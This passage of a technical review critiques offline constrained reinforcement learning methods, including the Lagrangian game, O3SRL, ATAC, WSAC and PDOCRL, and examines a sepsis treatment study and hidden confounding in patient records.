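No single price produces 2 litres of waste, because the learner places large orders below 0.25 and small ones above it. Le and colleagues therefore return a *mixture*, which draws one of the learned policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. Mixtures can achieve average waste levels between those of the individual policies, which guarantees that the game has an equilibrium as long as at least one policy keeps waste strictly below the limit.

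The mixture wastes 2 litres on average, but half its episodes follow a policy that wastes 4, twice the limit. This hardly matters if the grocer draws a policy every evening, since her waste will average out over a month. If she draws once and keeps the result for a year, she has a 50 percent chance of wasting 4 litres every evening. In a hospital that allows a 10 percent risk of complications, such a mixture could treat half the patients under a policy with a 20 percent risk.

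Le and colleagues suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick the one with the best estimates. In the example, only small orders stay within the limit, so the grocer would give up 50 euros an evening. The theorem for the mixture also doesn't cover the selected policy, and picking the best of many estimates favors policies whose performance was overestimated.

The problem doesn't arise when the cost limit is zero, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Costs in that paper are never negative, so a mixture can have zero expected cost only if every policy in it does. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves bounds on reward and constraints for the last policy alone. But both versions of its algorithm collect new trajectories as they learn, which an organisation with only old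 records can't do.

### The end-to-end theorem

Let π* be the best policy within the limits and π̂ the returned mixture. C̄ and Ḡ are upper bounds on the main and limited costs, and V̄ = C̄ + BḠ. With enough data, Le and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + \omega + \frac{(4+B)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon + 2\gamma^{K/2}\bar V\Big),$$

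$$G(\hat\pi) \le \tau + \frac{2(\bar V+\omega)}{B} + \frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\bar V}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\Big).$$

Here ε is the regression error, which shrinks with more data, and the terms with γ^{K/2} shrink with more repetitions of the regression.

The *concentration coefficient* β measures coverage. For each number of steps m, take the situation that some sequence of policies could reach most often compared with its share of the data:

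$$\beta(m) = \sup_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m}\ \max_{s,a}\ \frac{\Pr(s_m = s,\ a_m = a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad \beta = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1} m\,\gamma^{m-1}\beta(m).$$

The data distribution is μ, and β is a weighted average of the β(m). If some sequence of policies could produce a state and action 30 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the records contain that pair, the ratio of the two frequencies is 30. A coefficient of 100 makes the regression term ten times larger than a coefficient of 1 does, and offsetting that takes about 100 times as much data.

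The theorem assumes β is finite. Le and colleagues write that this holds whenever there are finitely many states and actions, but by their own definition β is infinite if the baseline never takes an action that another policy could take. Even a finite β can be huge. Their example is a combination lock, where one action moves a step forward and the other goes back to the start. With 20 positions and random actions, only one in 524,288 sequences of 19 moves reaches the end. Satija and colleagues object that there is no practical way to estimate β, since it depends on every possible policy.

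The second assumption is that the class of functions used in the regression is *closed under the Bellman operator*. If the class contains a function Q, it must also contain the exact target function that one update of Q produces. A table with an entry for every state and action satisfies this assumption, but it generally can't be checked for a neural network. If the class is too simple, some error remains no matter how many records there are.

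Later methods need weaker assumptions about the data or the function classes. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still assumes good coverage, but replaces closure with the weaker requirement that the classes contain the true value functions and certain importance weights. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) requires the data to cover only an optimal policy, but places a stronger condition on the functions. Its algorithm returns a policy that is nearly within the limits and nearly optimal, still measured against the best policy within the limits.

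The proof of Le and colleagues also has two gaps. The method evaluates each policy on the same records used to learn it, but the proof treats the regression target as fixed, as if it came from other data. And although the estimates for all T learned policies have to be accurate, the proof doesn't add up their failure probabilities. Dividing δ by T would close the second gap and add only a logarithm of T to the data requirement.

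### A term that doesn't shrink

A higher maximum price B should enforce the limit more strictly. But substituting V̄ = C̄ + BḠ into the printed bound gives

$$\frac{2(\bar V + \omega)}{B} = \frac{2\bar C + 2\omega}{B} + 2\bar G.$$

The term 2Ḡ does not depend on B. Since Ḡ is the largest possible limited cost, no policy's limited cost could exceed τ + 2Ḡ, so the printed bound rules out no policy.

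A lemma in the appendix proves that the estimated costs exceed their limits by at most 2(C̄ + ω)/B. The proof of the theorem loosens this bound by replacing C̄ with V̄, so keeping C̄ fixes the problem. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, the limited cost is the probability of falling into a hole, with τ = 0.1, C̄ = Ḡ = 1 and B = 30. Ignoring ω and the estimation errors, the theorem's bound allows a probability of 2.17, while the lemma's allows 0.167.

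Estimation errors are still a serious obstacle. The number of records required is at least 5,136 V̄⁴/ε² times a logarithmic factor greater than 1. With V̄ = 31, this is more than 4.7 billion records even for ε = 1, which allows an error as large as the whole range of each cost. The requirement also grows roughly with the fourth power of B.

### Better than what?

The theorem compares the new policy with the best policy within the limits, so it can hold even when the new policy fails the joint guarantee by earning the grocer less or wasting more than her baseline. If her baseline places large orders 60 percent of the time, she earns 160 euros and wastes 2.4 litres. The game with τ = 2 finds the best policy within the limit, which earns only 150 euros. If her baseline places large orders 25 percent of the time, she earns 125 euros and wastes 1 litre. The same solution then earns more but doubles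 her waste.

If τ were set to the baseline's own cost, the baseline would be within the limit. The best policy within the limit would then earn at least as much reward as the baseline, so the theorem would bound the loss relative to the baseline. But the slack in that bound depends on β, which is unknown, so the user could neither choose the slack in advance nor calculate it afterwards. In practice, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about performance relative to the baseline.

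### A frozen lake, a race track and the random grids

Le and colleagues first tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid with holes, using 5,000 recorded trajectories. They limited the probability of falling into a hole to 0.1, about 75 percent of the behavior policy's cost. The learned mixtures always stayed within this limit in test runs, and their performance on the main objective approached that of a policy trained by trial and error without the limit. They clearly outperformed the behavior policy on both the main objective and cost.

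The paper's main text describes the behavior policy as following the shortest path with some random actions mixed in, but the appendix gives 95 percent random actions. If the appendix is right, the data probably covered the grid very well, which is the easy case for this method.

The second test was a car-racing game in which the policy saw only the screen's pixels and chose among 12 actions. The data were about 1,500 trajectories with 94,000 transitions, recorded from a randomised version of an agent that had learned by playing. The two limits capped braking and distance from the middle of the lane, each at about 75 percent of that agent's value. The mixture braked too much in the first few rounds, but the final mixture met both limits and drove about as well as an agent trained without them. For comparison, the team ran the same learning method with a grid of fixed penalty weights, and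 only about 10 percent of the resulting policies met both limits.

This game also shows why they avoided importance sampling. The policies always choose the same action in the same state, and episodes lasted up to 469 steps. A recorded trajectory almost never matches such a policy from start to finish, so importance sampling typically estimated a return of zero. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate.

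When Satija and colleagues ran the original code for the method on their random grids, it did worse than the baseline on at least one objective far more often than S-OPT did, especially with few trajectories. They tried maximum penalty weights from 1 to 100 and seven learning rates, but with little data no combination gave a low failure rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method is designed to meet a fixed limit rather than match the baseline.

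The duality gap had converged even in the runs with high failure rates. The method calculates the gap from *estimated* costs, so a small gap means it has solved the estimated problem, which may differ a lot from the real one. Tuning is also difficult for related methods. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes another Lagrangian method as unstable because its multiplier is hard to tune.

### Using the game to find candidates

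The game can still be useful if a held-out test supplies the guarantee. The grocer could run it on her training records, setting τ slightly below the baseline's estimated waste to give the candidate some margin in the test. She would then choose one policy or the whole mixture before testing its profit and waste against the baseline's.

The guarantee then doesn't depend on β, the function class or the duality gap. If the game's estimates are wrong, the candidate will probably fail, and the grocer only misses a chance to improve.

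Testing a mixture is simple in principle. The probability of a trajectory under the mixture is the average of its probabilities under the T policies, so its importance weight is the average of their weights:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t.$$

But each of these policies is deterministic, so over long trajectories nearly all the weights are zero and a few are very large. Mixing in the baseline can help, but only if the grocer randomizes between the two policies at each action. If she instead picks one at random for a whole episode, the mixture can't pass a zero-slack test that the candidate fails, just as with one-off decisions. She could also use fitted Q evaluation on the training data as the model in a doubly robust test, as Le and colleagues mention.

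Satija and colleagues used other learners to generate candidates for H-OPT, so we don't yet know how the Lagrangian game would compare.

### Learning without a separate evaluation step

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two-player game but drop the evaluation step. By their count, each round of the 2019 algorithm calls a learning method twice and an evaluation method four times, which is slow. They also argue that evaluation errors can grow exponentially over the rounds. Le and colleagues' analysis doesn't support this, since each round learns a new policy from scratch and the errors are averaged.

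The O3SRL method allows only K fixed weights on the cost, such as 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. In each round, it draws one weight, learns a policy to maximize the reward minus the weighted cost, and estimates that policy's value. A *bandit algorithm*, which learns from the results of the options it tries, then makes weights that led to low policy values more likely to be drawn. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, high weights produce low values, so the method comes to use them more often.

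Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average policy and price approach an equilibrium, with an error of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{RL}}(n) + \sqrt{K/T} + 1/K.$$

The first term is the error of the learning method with n records, and the last comes from using only K prices. The result holds only on average over datasets and provides no failure probability δ. It also assumes that the learning method returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value. With old records, the learning method has to make that estimate off-policy, and its estimates tend to be too high.

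The version they tested makes two further changes that the theorems don't cover. It performs only ten small updates to the policy per round instead of learning a new one, and it returns the last policy because storing all of them would take too much memory. Returning a single policy also avoids the random draw.

In simulation, on eight robot-control tasks with a strict cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. On seven further tasks with a limit of 10, it met the limit on six. But these averages come from only three training runs per task. On one task with a simulated drone, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 times the limit. Since costs can't be negative, these figures imply that one run was at about twice the limit and the other two were near zero, so an organisation that trained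 only one policy could have got one that exceeded the limit.

The maximum price also matters a great deal. Chemingui and colleagues write that any positive maximum gives an equivalent problem, but the grocer's example contradicts this. With a maximum of 0.2, large orders always have the lower combined cost, so she wastes 4 litres every evening. The researchers' own experiments also suggest that the maximum matters. On another drone task, the average cost was 13 times the limit with a maximum price of 2, and 0.23 times the limit with a maximum of 5.

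They found this out by running the policies in a simulator, which a user with only old records can't do. Such a user would need a test on held-out records, but the main version of O3SRL outputs one exact action from a continuous range, such as a precise motor force, and the records will almost never contain exactly that action. To use importance sampling, the user would have to add random noise to the policy's actions, then test and deploy the noisy version.

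## Pessimism relative to a reference policy

The Lagrangian game takes its cost estimates at face value, so it can exploit their errors. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as subtracting a penalty from each action's estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty. The policy then avoids actions with little data behind them. But a cautious estimate of a policy's return doesn't tell the grocer whether the policy beats her present one. Suppose two sets of values, in euros per evening, fit her records equally well:

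| | Usual order | New order | New minus usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of values | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Second set of values | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Worst case | 60 | 70 | −10 |

Under ordinary pessimism, she picks the new order because its worst case is 70 euros, compared with 60 for the usual one. If the first set is right, she ends up 10 euros worse off than with the usual order. *Relative pessimism* maximises the worst-case difference from a reference policy, which here is the usual order. The worst-case difference is −10 euros for the new order and 0 for the usual one, so she keeps the usual one.

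### Why copying the reference scores zero

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea for a single reward, with the baseline as the reference. Their method, ATAC, uses the performance difference lemma in the opposite direction from S-OPT. If J is the return per step (the usual return times 1 − γ), then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

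The average runs over the states and actions that the baseline produces, so nobody has to know how often the new policy visits each state. Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the *new* policy, and Q^π(s, π) is its average over the new policy's actions. These values are unknown, so ATAC trains a function f, the *critic*, to stand in for them:

$$\begin{aligned}
L(\pi,f) &= \mathbb{E}_b\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big],\\
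E(\pi,f) &= \mathbb{E}_b\Big[\big(f(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big],\\
f^{\pi} &\in \arg\min_f\; L(\pi,f) + \beta E(\pi,f), \qquad \hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi\; L(\pi,f^{\pi}).
\end{aligned}$$

E is the squared *Bellman error*, which is zero if each value equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The critic therefore makes the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline, while β sets how closely the critic must fit the data.

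If the new policy copies the baseline, f(s, π) is just the average of f(s, a), so L is exactly zero for every f, even a nonsensical one. For any other policy, the true values have no Bellman error, so if the critic's function class contains them,

$$L(\pi,f^{\pi}) \le L(\pi,f^{\pi}) + \beta E(\pi,f^{\pi}) \le L(\pi,Q^{\pi}) = J(\pi) - J(\pi_b).$$

The score is a lower bound on a policy's true improvement over the baseline. Copying the baseline is always an option and scores zero, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least zero and can't be worse than the baseline.

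This works for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the method ignores rewards and only imitates the baseline, and higher values make it less pessimistic. Estimating from N records adds an error, which vanishes as N grows if β grows more slowly than N. A wide range of safe settings helps someone who can't try policies out. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the baseline for β from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range of settings.

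The learner must be able to copy the behavior policy, though. ATAC's median score over ten runs was above the baseline's on all 12 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, but below it on all eight datasets based on human demonstrations with a robot hand. In one object-moving task, the score fell from the baseline's 86.1 to 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class did not contain the behavior policy. They also chose β for each dataset by running policies in the simulator.

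### Weighted averages instead of squared errors

ATAC can also compete with other policies that the data cover, but its error then shrinks only as 1/N^(1/3), so a tenfold smaller error takes 1,000 times as many records. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to 1/√N, or 100 times as many, by replacing the squared error with

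$$E(\pi,f) = \max_{w \in W}\Big|\mathbb{E}_b\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

Each function w in the class W weights some states and actions more than others, and the critic's weighted average error has to be small for every w. The proof needs only these averages, in which positive and negative errors cancel. A squared error can be much larger, and it also includes the randomness of the next state. Correcting for that randomness requires the closure assumption that Le and colleagues make, but the weighted average doesn't need this assumption.

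For a comparison with a given reference, W must contain the ratio of the reference's visits to the baseline's. The measure of coverage is

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_b[w(s,a)^2]}.$$

C can be much smaller than the largest ratio. Suppose an action makes up one in 10,000 records and the reference takes it one time in 100. The largest ratio is 100, but C is only about 1.4. If the reference is the baseline, every ratio is 1 and so is C.

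### One critic for reward and one for cost

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to costs. Their method, WSAC, treats a higher cost as worse and solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\pi &\in \arg\max_\pi\; L(\pi,f_r^{\pi}) - \lambda\,\max\{L(\pi,f_c^{\pi}),\,0\},\\
f_r^{\pi} &\in \arg\min_f\; L(\pi,f) + \beta E_r(\pi,f),\\
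f_c^{\pi} &\in \arg\min_f\; -\lambda L(\pi,f) + \beta E_c(\pi,f).
\end{aligned}$$

The reward critic uses the lowest estimate of the new policy's reward relative to the baseline that is consistent with the data, and the cost critic uses the highest estimate of its cost that is consistent with the data. E_r and E_c are weighted Bellman errors for reward and cost.

The penalty applies only when the new policy's estimated cost exceeds the baseline's. Suppose a policy has a worst-case gain of 0.08 in reward and a worst-case increase of 0.01 in cost. With λ = 20, its score is 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12, so copying the baseline is better. With λ = 5, its score is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, so the new policy is better. A cost below the baseline's doesn't raise the score, so a saving on waste can't make up for lower takings, as it could in a weighted sum.

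With unlimited data, exact optimisation and function classes that contain the true values, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the baseline, and its cost exceeds the baseline's by at most 1/λ per step. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and costs between −1 and 1.

### What the theorem says

WSAC's authors summarise their result as outperforming any reference policy at the same level of safety. The theorem itself says "no worse, up to an error". With probability at least 1 − δ,

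$$\begin{aligned}
J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_r(\bar\pi) &\le O\big(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + C\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}\big) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}},\\
J_c(\bar\pi) - J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}}) &\le O\big(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + C\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}\big) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{V_{\max}}{\lambda},\\
\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} &= V_{\max}C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{V_{\max}B\ln(M/\delta)}{N}.
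\end{aligned}$$

The policy π̄ is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, and V_max is 1/(1 − γ). B is the largest weight in W, and M is the number of possible combinations of critics, policies and weights. ε₁ is the function classes' error in approximating the true values, and ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation. "Any reference" means any policy in the policy class whose visit ratio is in W. The data need to cover only that policy, whereas the analysis of the Lagrangian game requires them to cover every policy.

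For a general reference, the theorem sets β = 2. If the reference is the baseline, β can take any value that grows more slowly than √N. The printed bound for that case omits a factor of β + 1 that appears in the proof.

The term V_max/λ doesn't shrink with more data. With γ = 0.99, it is 100/λ. Two policies can differ in cost by at most 2 per step, so the bound is vacuous unless λ exceeds 50. A slack of 0.05 requires λ = 2,000. Such a large penalty makes optimisation harder, because the standard bound on ε_opt grows with the range of the scores. With four actions, reducing ε_opt to 0.05 would take about 11 trillion rounds in the worst case.

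### A reference that chooses at random

The printed algorithm differs from the objective above in a way that breaks the theorem. When it updates the policy, it scores each action separately:

$$f_r(s,a) - \lambda\,\max\{f_c(s,a) - f_c(s,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\,0\}.$$

Suppose the grocer's large orders each have a reward and a cost of 1, her small orders have a reward and a cost of 0, and the reference places each kind half the time. The reference's average cost is then 0.5. With λ = 10, a small order scores 0 and a large one scores 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4. So however many records she has, the algorithm learns to place only small orders, which earn a reward of 0 instead of the reference's average of 0.5.

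The proof treats the reference's own penalty as zero, but here it averages 2.5. The penalty is zero if the reference always takes the same action in a given state. But if that reference is also the baseline, the records contain no other actions to learn from. A simple fix is to average the cost over the policy's actions in each state before comparing it with the reference's. Copying the reference then scores zero again, and standard online optimisation methods can handle the new objective.

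When the reference policy is not the baseline, the cost critic also needs a different β. Its pessimism term is multiplied by λ, so β = 2 gives the Bellman error a relative weight of only 2/λ, but the proof requires a weight of 2. Setting β = 2λ for this critic would fix that.

### Whether the bound can certify a policy

To use even the repaired theorem as a certificate, the grocer would have to put a number on every term.

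| Term | Can she calculate it from her records and settings? |
|---|---|
| N, δ, γ and λ | yes |
| Coverage C | it is 1 if the reference is the baseline; otherwise she has to assume a limit |
| Number of combinations M | yes for finite classes, but it is enormous for neural networks |
| Misfit of the function classes, ε₁ | no, because it depends on the true values of every policy in the class |
| Optimisation error ε_opt | there is a bound if she updates each state separately, but none for ordinary neural-network training |
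| Constants hidden by O(·) | the theorem doesn't state them |

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) extends the theory to policies that share parameters between states, such as neural networks, but only for a single reward.

The misfit is the most serious obstacle. It is usually assumed to be zero, but no amount of data from one baseline can confirm this for all policies. Even under that assumption, the bound would be useless for networks of ordinary size. For two critics and a policy with 100,000 parameters each, stored as 32-bit numbers, ln M is about 6.7 million. If γ = 0.99, C = 1 and the hidden constants were 1, a statistical error of 0.05 would require about 27 trillion records.

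S-OPT's bound is also very loose, but a user can at least calculate it. WSAC's theorem gives a reason to expect the method to approach the reference policy's performance as data grow. The grocer can't use it to determine whether a policy learned from her own records is safe, so she would still need a held-out test.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four continuous-control tasks. In two, a ball or a car must circle quickly without leaving a safe zone. In the others, a small robot must press the right button or push a box to a goal while avoiding hazards. They compared WSAC with six other methods under a fixed cost limit of 40 per episode. In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit. "Imitation" is a policy that copies the recorded actions, so it approximates the baseline.

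| Task | Imitation, reward | Imitation, cost | WSAC, reward | WSAC, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a circle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Car on a circle | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pressing a button | 0.26 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a box | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

WSAC was the only one of the seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Its cost was also lower than imitation's on all four tasks. But its reward was only about half of imitation's on the last two, so it did not meet the standard of the joint guarantee on those tasks. Its reward on them was also lower than imitation's when the team averaged over three cost limits. With only three training runs per setting, the differences are uncertain.

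The tested program also differs from the one in the theorem. It uses the ordinary squared Bellman error, keeps λ between 1 and 20, and adds a setting that inflates the cost estimates. The results therefore support the general design more than the proof.

In a small problem with a finite set of states, the team removed one component of the method at a time. Removing the weighted Bellman error raised the cost from 0.014 to 0.323, above the limit of 0.1, and lowered the reward from 0.788 to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty made no measurable difference to the cost or the reward, although the paper credits the penalty with raising the reward.

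### Later methods return to fixed limits

PDOCRL, the algorithm in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, needs data only on an optimal policy, although Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods with adjustable multipliers can't avoid needing data on every policy. The paper criticises WSAC for having to solve a min-max problem that is intractable in general. PDOCRL bounds reward and costs together, with an error of order 1/√N, but it measures costs against fixed limits.

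For a single reward, a version of PDOCRL can compete with any policy that the data cover. To get something close to the joint guarantee when there are also cost limits, an organisation would have to set those limits to its baseline's costs, as with the Lagrangian game. The data would then have to cover the best policy within those limits, not just the baseline, and some policy would have to beat the baseline on every cost by a known margin. If no policy does, the organisation would have to loosen the limits, which adds slack to the guarantee.

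In its own tests, PDOCRL was the only one of eight methods to keep its average cost within the limit on all eight simulated tasks. Its average reward was 0.30, compared with 0.64 for imitation, whose cost was more than three times the limit. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, PDOCRL's rewards were 0.03 and 0.00, so it probably stayed safe there by hardly moving. WSAC's tests, which used three cost limits, also included the ball and car tasks. WSAC's rewards there were 0.74 and 0.65, while PDOCRL's were 0.61 and 0.63, with lower costs on both tasks.

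Other recent work applies pessimism to reward and cost without a reference policy. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates of unsafe or unfamiliar actions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* pairs a conservative estimate of hazard with a pessimistic estimate of reward. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to minimise cost first and then fine-tune it for reward, with a penalty that discourages it from becoming unsafe again. They derive bounds on safety violations and lost reward, but relative to a fixed cost budget.

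## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Hospitals keep detailed records of treatment but can't try an untested policy on patients. Satija and colleagues' one test of S-OPT and H-OPT on real data used records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for a given patient are often uncertain.

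### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

The data cover 20,954 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Of these, 2,888 died. The team divided each stay into four-hour steps. They used 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, to sort the patients' conditions into 750 clusters, which serve as the states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors. The reward at the end of the stay is +100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise. The cost is 10 each time the chosen action occurs fewer than 10 times in the training data for that state.

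The table shows average returns over ten random splits of the patients, as a doubly robust estimator calculated them from test records.

| Weights | Method | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum with advantage constraints | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Survival only | S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
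| Equal | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal | S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Optimising survival alone gives by far the highest estimated return but doubles the rare-treatment cost. With the same weights, S-OPT gains only 1.3 points. H-OPT scored 65.95, the same figure the paper gives elsewhere for the doctors, so it probably just returned the baseline. With equal weights, even the plain weighted sum does better than the doctors on both objectives. Satija and colleagues attribute this to a lucky choice of weights that would be hard to find in general.

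The policies differ most in their use of vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often give none. The survival-only policy recommends them in 562 of those states, with a large dose in 295. S-OPT with equal weights recommends them in 93, with a large dose in 47. On average, the data contain about 5 observations of each choice the survival-only policy makes, compared with 61 for S-OPT's choices and 138 for the doctors' most common choices.

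Keeping rare treatments in the data and assigning them a cost gave a survival return of 86.8. Deleting them is simpler, but the ordinary method's return fell to 11.3 when the team deleted every choice with fewer than 100 observations.

### What the sepsis study certified

The team ran S-OPT with δ = 1, which gives no guarantee, and tuned only the budget ε. The survival-only policy used ε = 0.01. Even with a smaller δ, the theorem would allow a loss of 0.01 × 100/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, enough to take the survival return from 65 to −35. With equal weights, S-OPT gives the same result with or without a budget, and the weighted sum does about as well without any constraints. The restraint with vasopressors therefore seems to come from penalizing rare treatments, not from the guarantee.

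The estimated returns are also hard to believe. About 86 percent of the patients survived, which would give an average return of 72.4 without discounting. The doctors' return of 64.8 is about a tenth lower because discounting at γ = 0.99 shrinks a reward that comes at the end of the stay. If every patient survived and stays were the same length as now, the return would be about 89. A return of 97.7 would require every patient to survive and finish treatment within about ten hours. S-OPT's return of 86.8 would require mortality to fall from 13.8 percent to roughly 1.5 percent, unless stays also became shorter.

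The choice of estimator can also change whether a policy appears safe. With ε = 0.1 and survival-only weights, S-OPT's estimated rare-treatment cost is 12.3 under one estimator and 13.8 under another, compared with 13.6 for the doctors.

The cost also measures how rare a treatment is, not how harmful it is. A rare treatment may be right for an unusual patient, and a common one may damage the kidneys. A policy that caused more kidney damage could therefore pass if its choices were common and its estimated survival was high enough. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as a claim that these policies are ready for use in intensive care.

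### Reasons for treatment that the records leave out

The methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. If something is missing, a problem called *unmeasured confounding*, even a perfect estimate of survival from these records could be wrong about the effect of a new policy.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are much sicker. The doctors give a vasopressor to 80 percent of the sicker patients and 20 percent of the others. The death rates in the table are invented.

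| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Other patients | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Average in the records | 25 percent | 16 percent |
| True average if all 1,000 got the same treatment | 17.5 percent | 25 percent |

The drug saves lives among both sicker and less sick patients, but it looks deadly in the records because the sicker patients usually get it. Judging by the records, withholding the drug would lower the death rate from 20.5 percent to 16 percent, but it would actually raise it to 25 percent. More data would make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer, and the policy of withholding the drug would pass a test on held-out records almost every time.

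Imitating the doctors isn't quite safe either. A program that gave the drug to a random half of these patients would match the recorded frequencies exactly, but 21.3 percent of the patients would die, because the program has no information about who is sicker. If no new policy passes the test, the hospital should leave the decision to its doctors rather than to a program that copies their averages.

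*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a case from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause. In the observational data, women who took hormones had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously common. One likely explanation for the difference is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

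Severity of illness can distort a comparison even when the records include it. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared learned policies for preventing blood clots with doctors' choices for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months. One policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, or roughly 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6, with a p-value of 0.0002. A standard check suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain the gain. Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's reward from their condition on arrival, subtracted that prediction from the actual reward, and retrained the policy. The gain fell to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291.

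In theory, the subtraction should have changed almost nothing, because a patient's condition on arrival is the same under every policy and cancels when their returns are compared. Instead, the gain fell by 75 percent, which suggests that the original evaluation had mistaken part of the difference between mild and severe strokes for an effect of treatment. Rhee estimates that the correction could hide up to 27 percent of a real effect, which is too little to explain the whole drop. Importance sampling could not resolve the question, because its weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 0.2 percent of the number of records.

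### Improvement when confounding is limited

Kallus and Zhou don't assume that hidden confounding is absent. They ask the user for a limit on its strength and look for a policy that beats the baseline under any confounding within that limit. Let ẽ be the recorded probability that patients in a given state received a certain treatment, and e the true probability for one of them, which may also depend on things that nobody recorded. The user chooses a number Γ (gamma) such that

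$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, hidden reasons can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. A patient's importance weight would normally be based on 1/ẽ, but now the correct value W can lie anywhere in the range

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde e}-1\Big) \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde e}-1\Big).$$

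The method scores each policy by its worst-case difference from the baseline over all weights in these ranges, then picks the policy with the best score. As with relative pessimism, the baseline scores zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. This holds only if Γ is large enough.

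In the vasopressor example, suppose a guideline recommends the drug for everyone in this state, and the candidate policy gives it to nobody. Half the patients received the drug, so ẽ = 0.5.

| Γ | Highest possible death rate without the drug | Lowest possible death rate with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 percent | 25.0 percent | stop the drug |
| 1.3 | 19.8 percent | 20.4 percent | stop the drug |
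| 1.4 | 21.1 percent | 19.2 percent | keep the guideline |
| 4 | 43.2 percent | 7.7 percent | keep the guideline |

A Γ of 4 is enough to cover the doctors' behavior here, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for the sicker patients and 1 to 1 in the records. A user who chose a Γ below about 1.32 would still make the fatal mistake.

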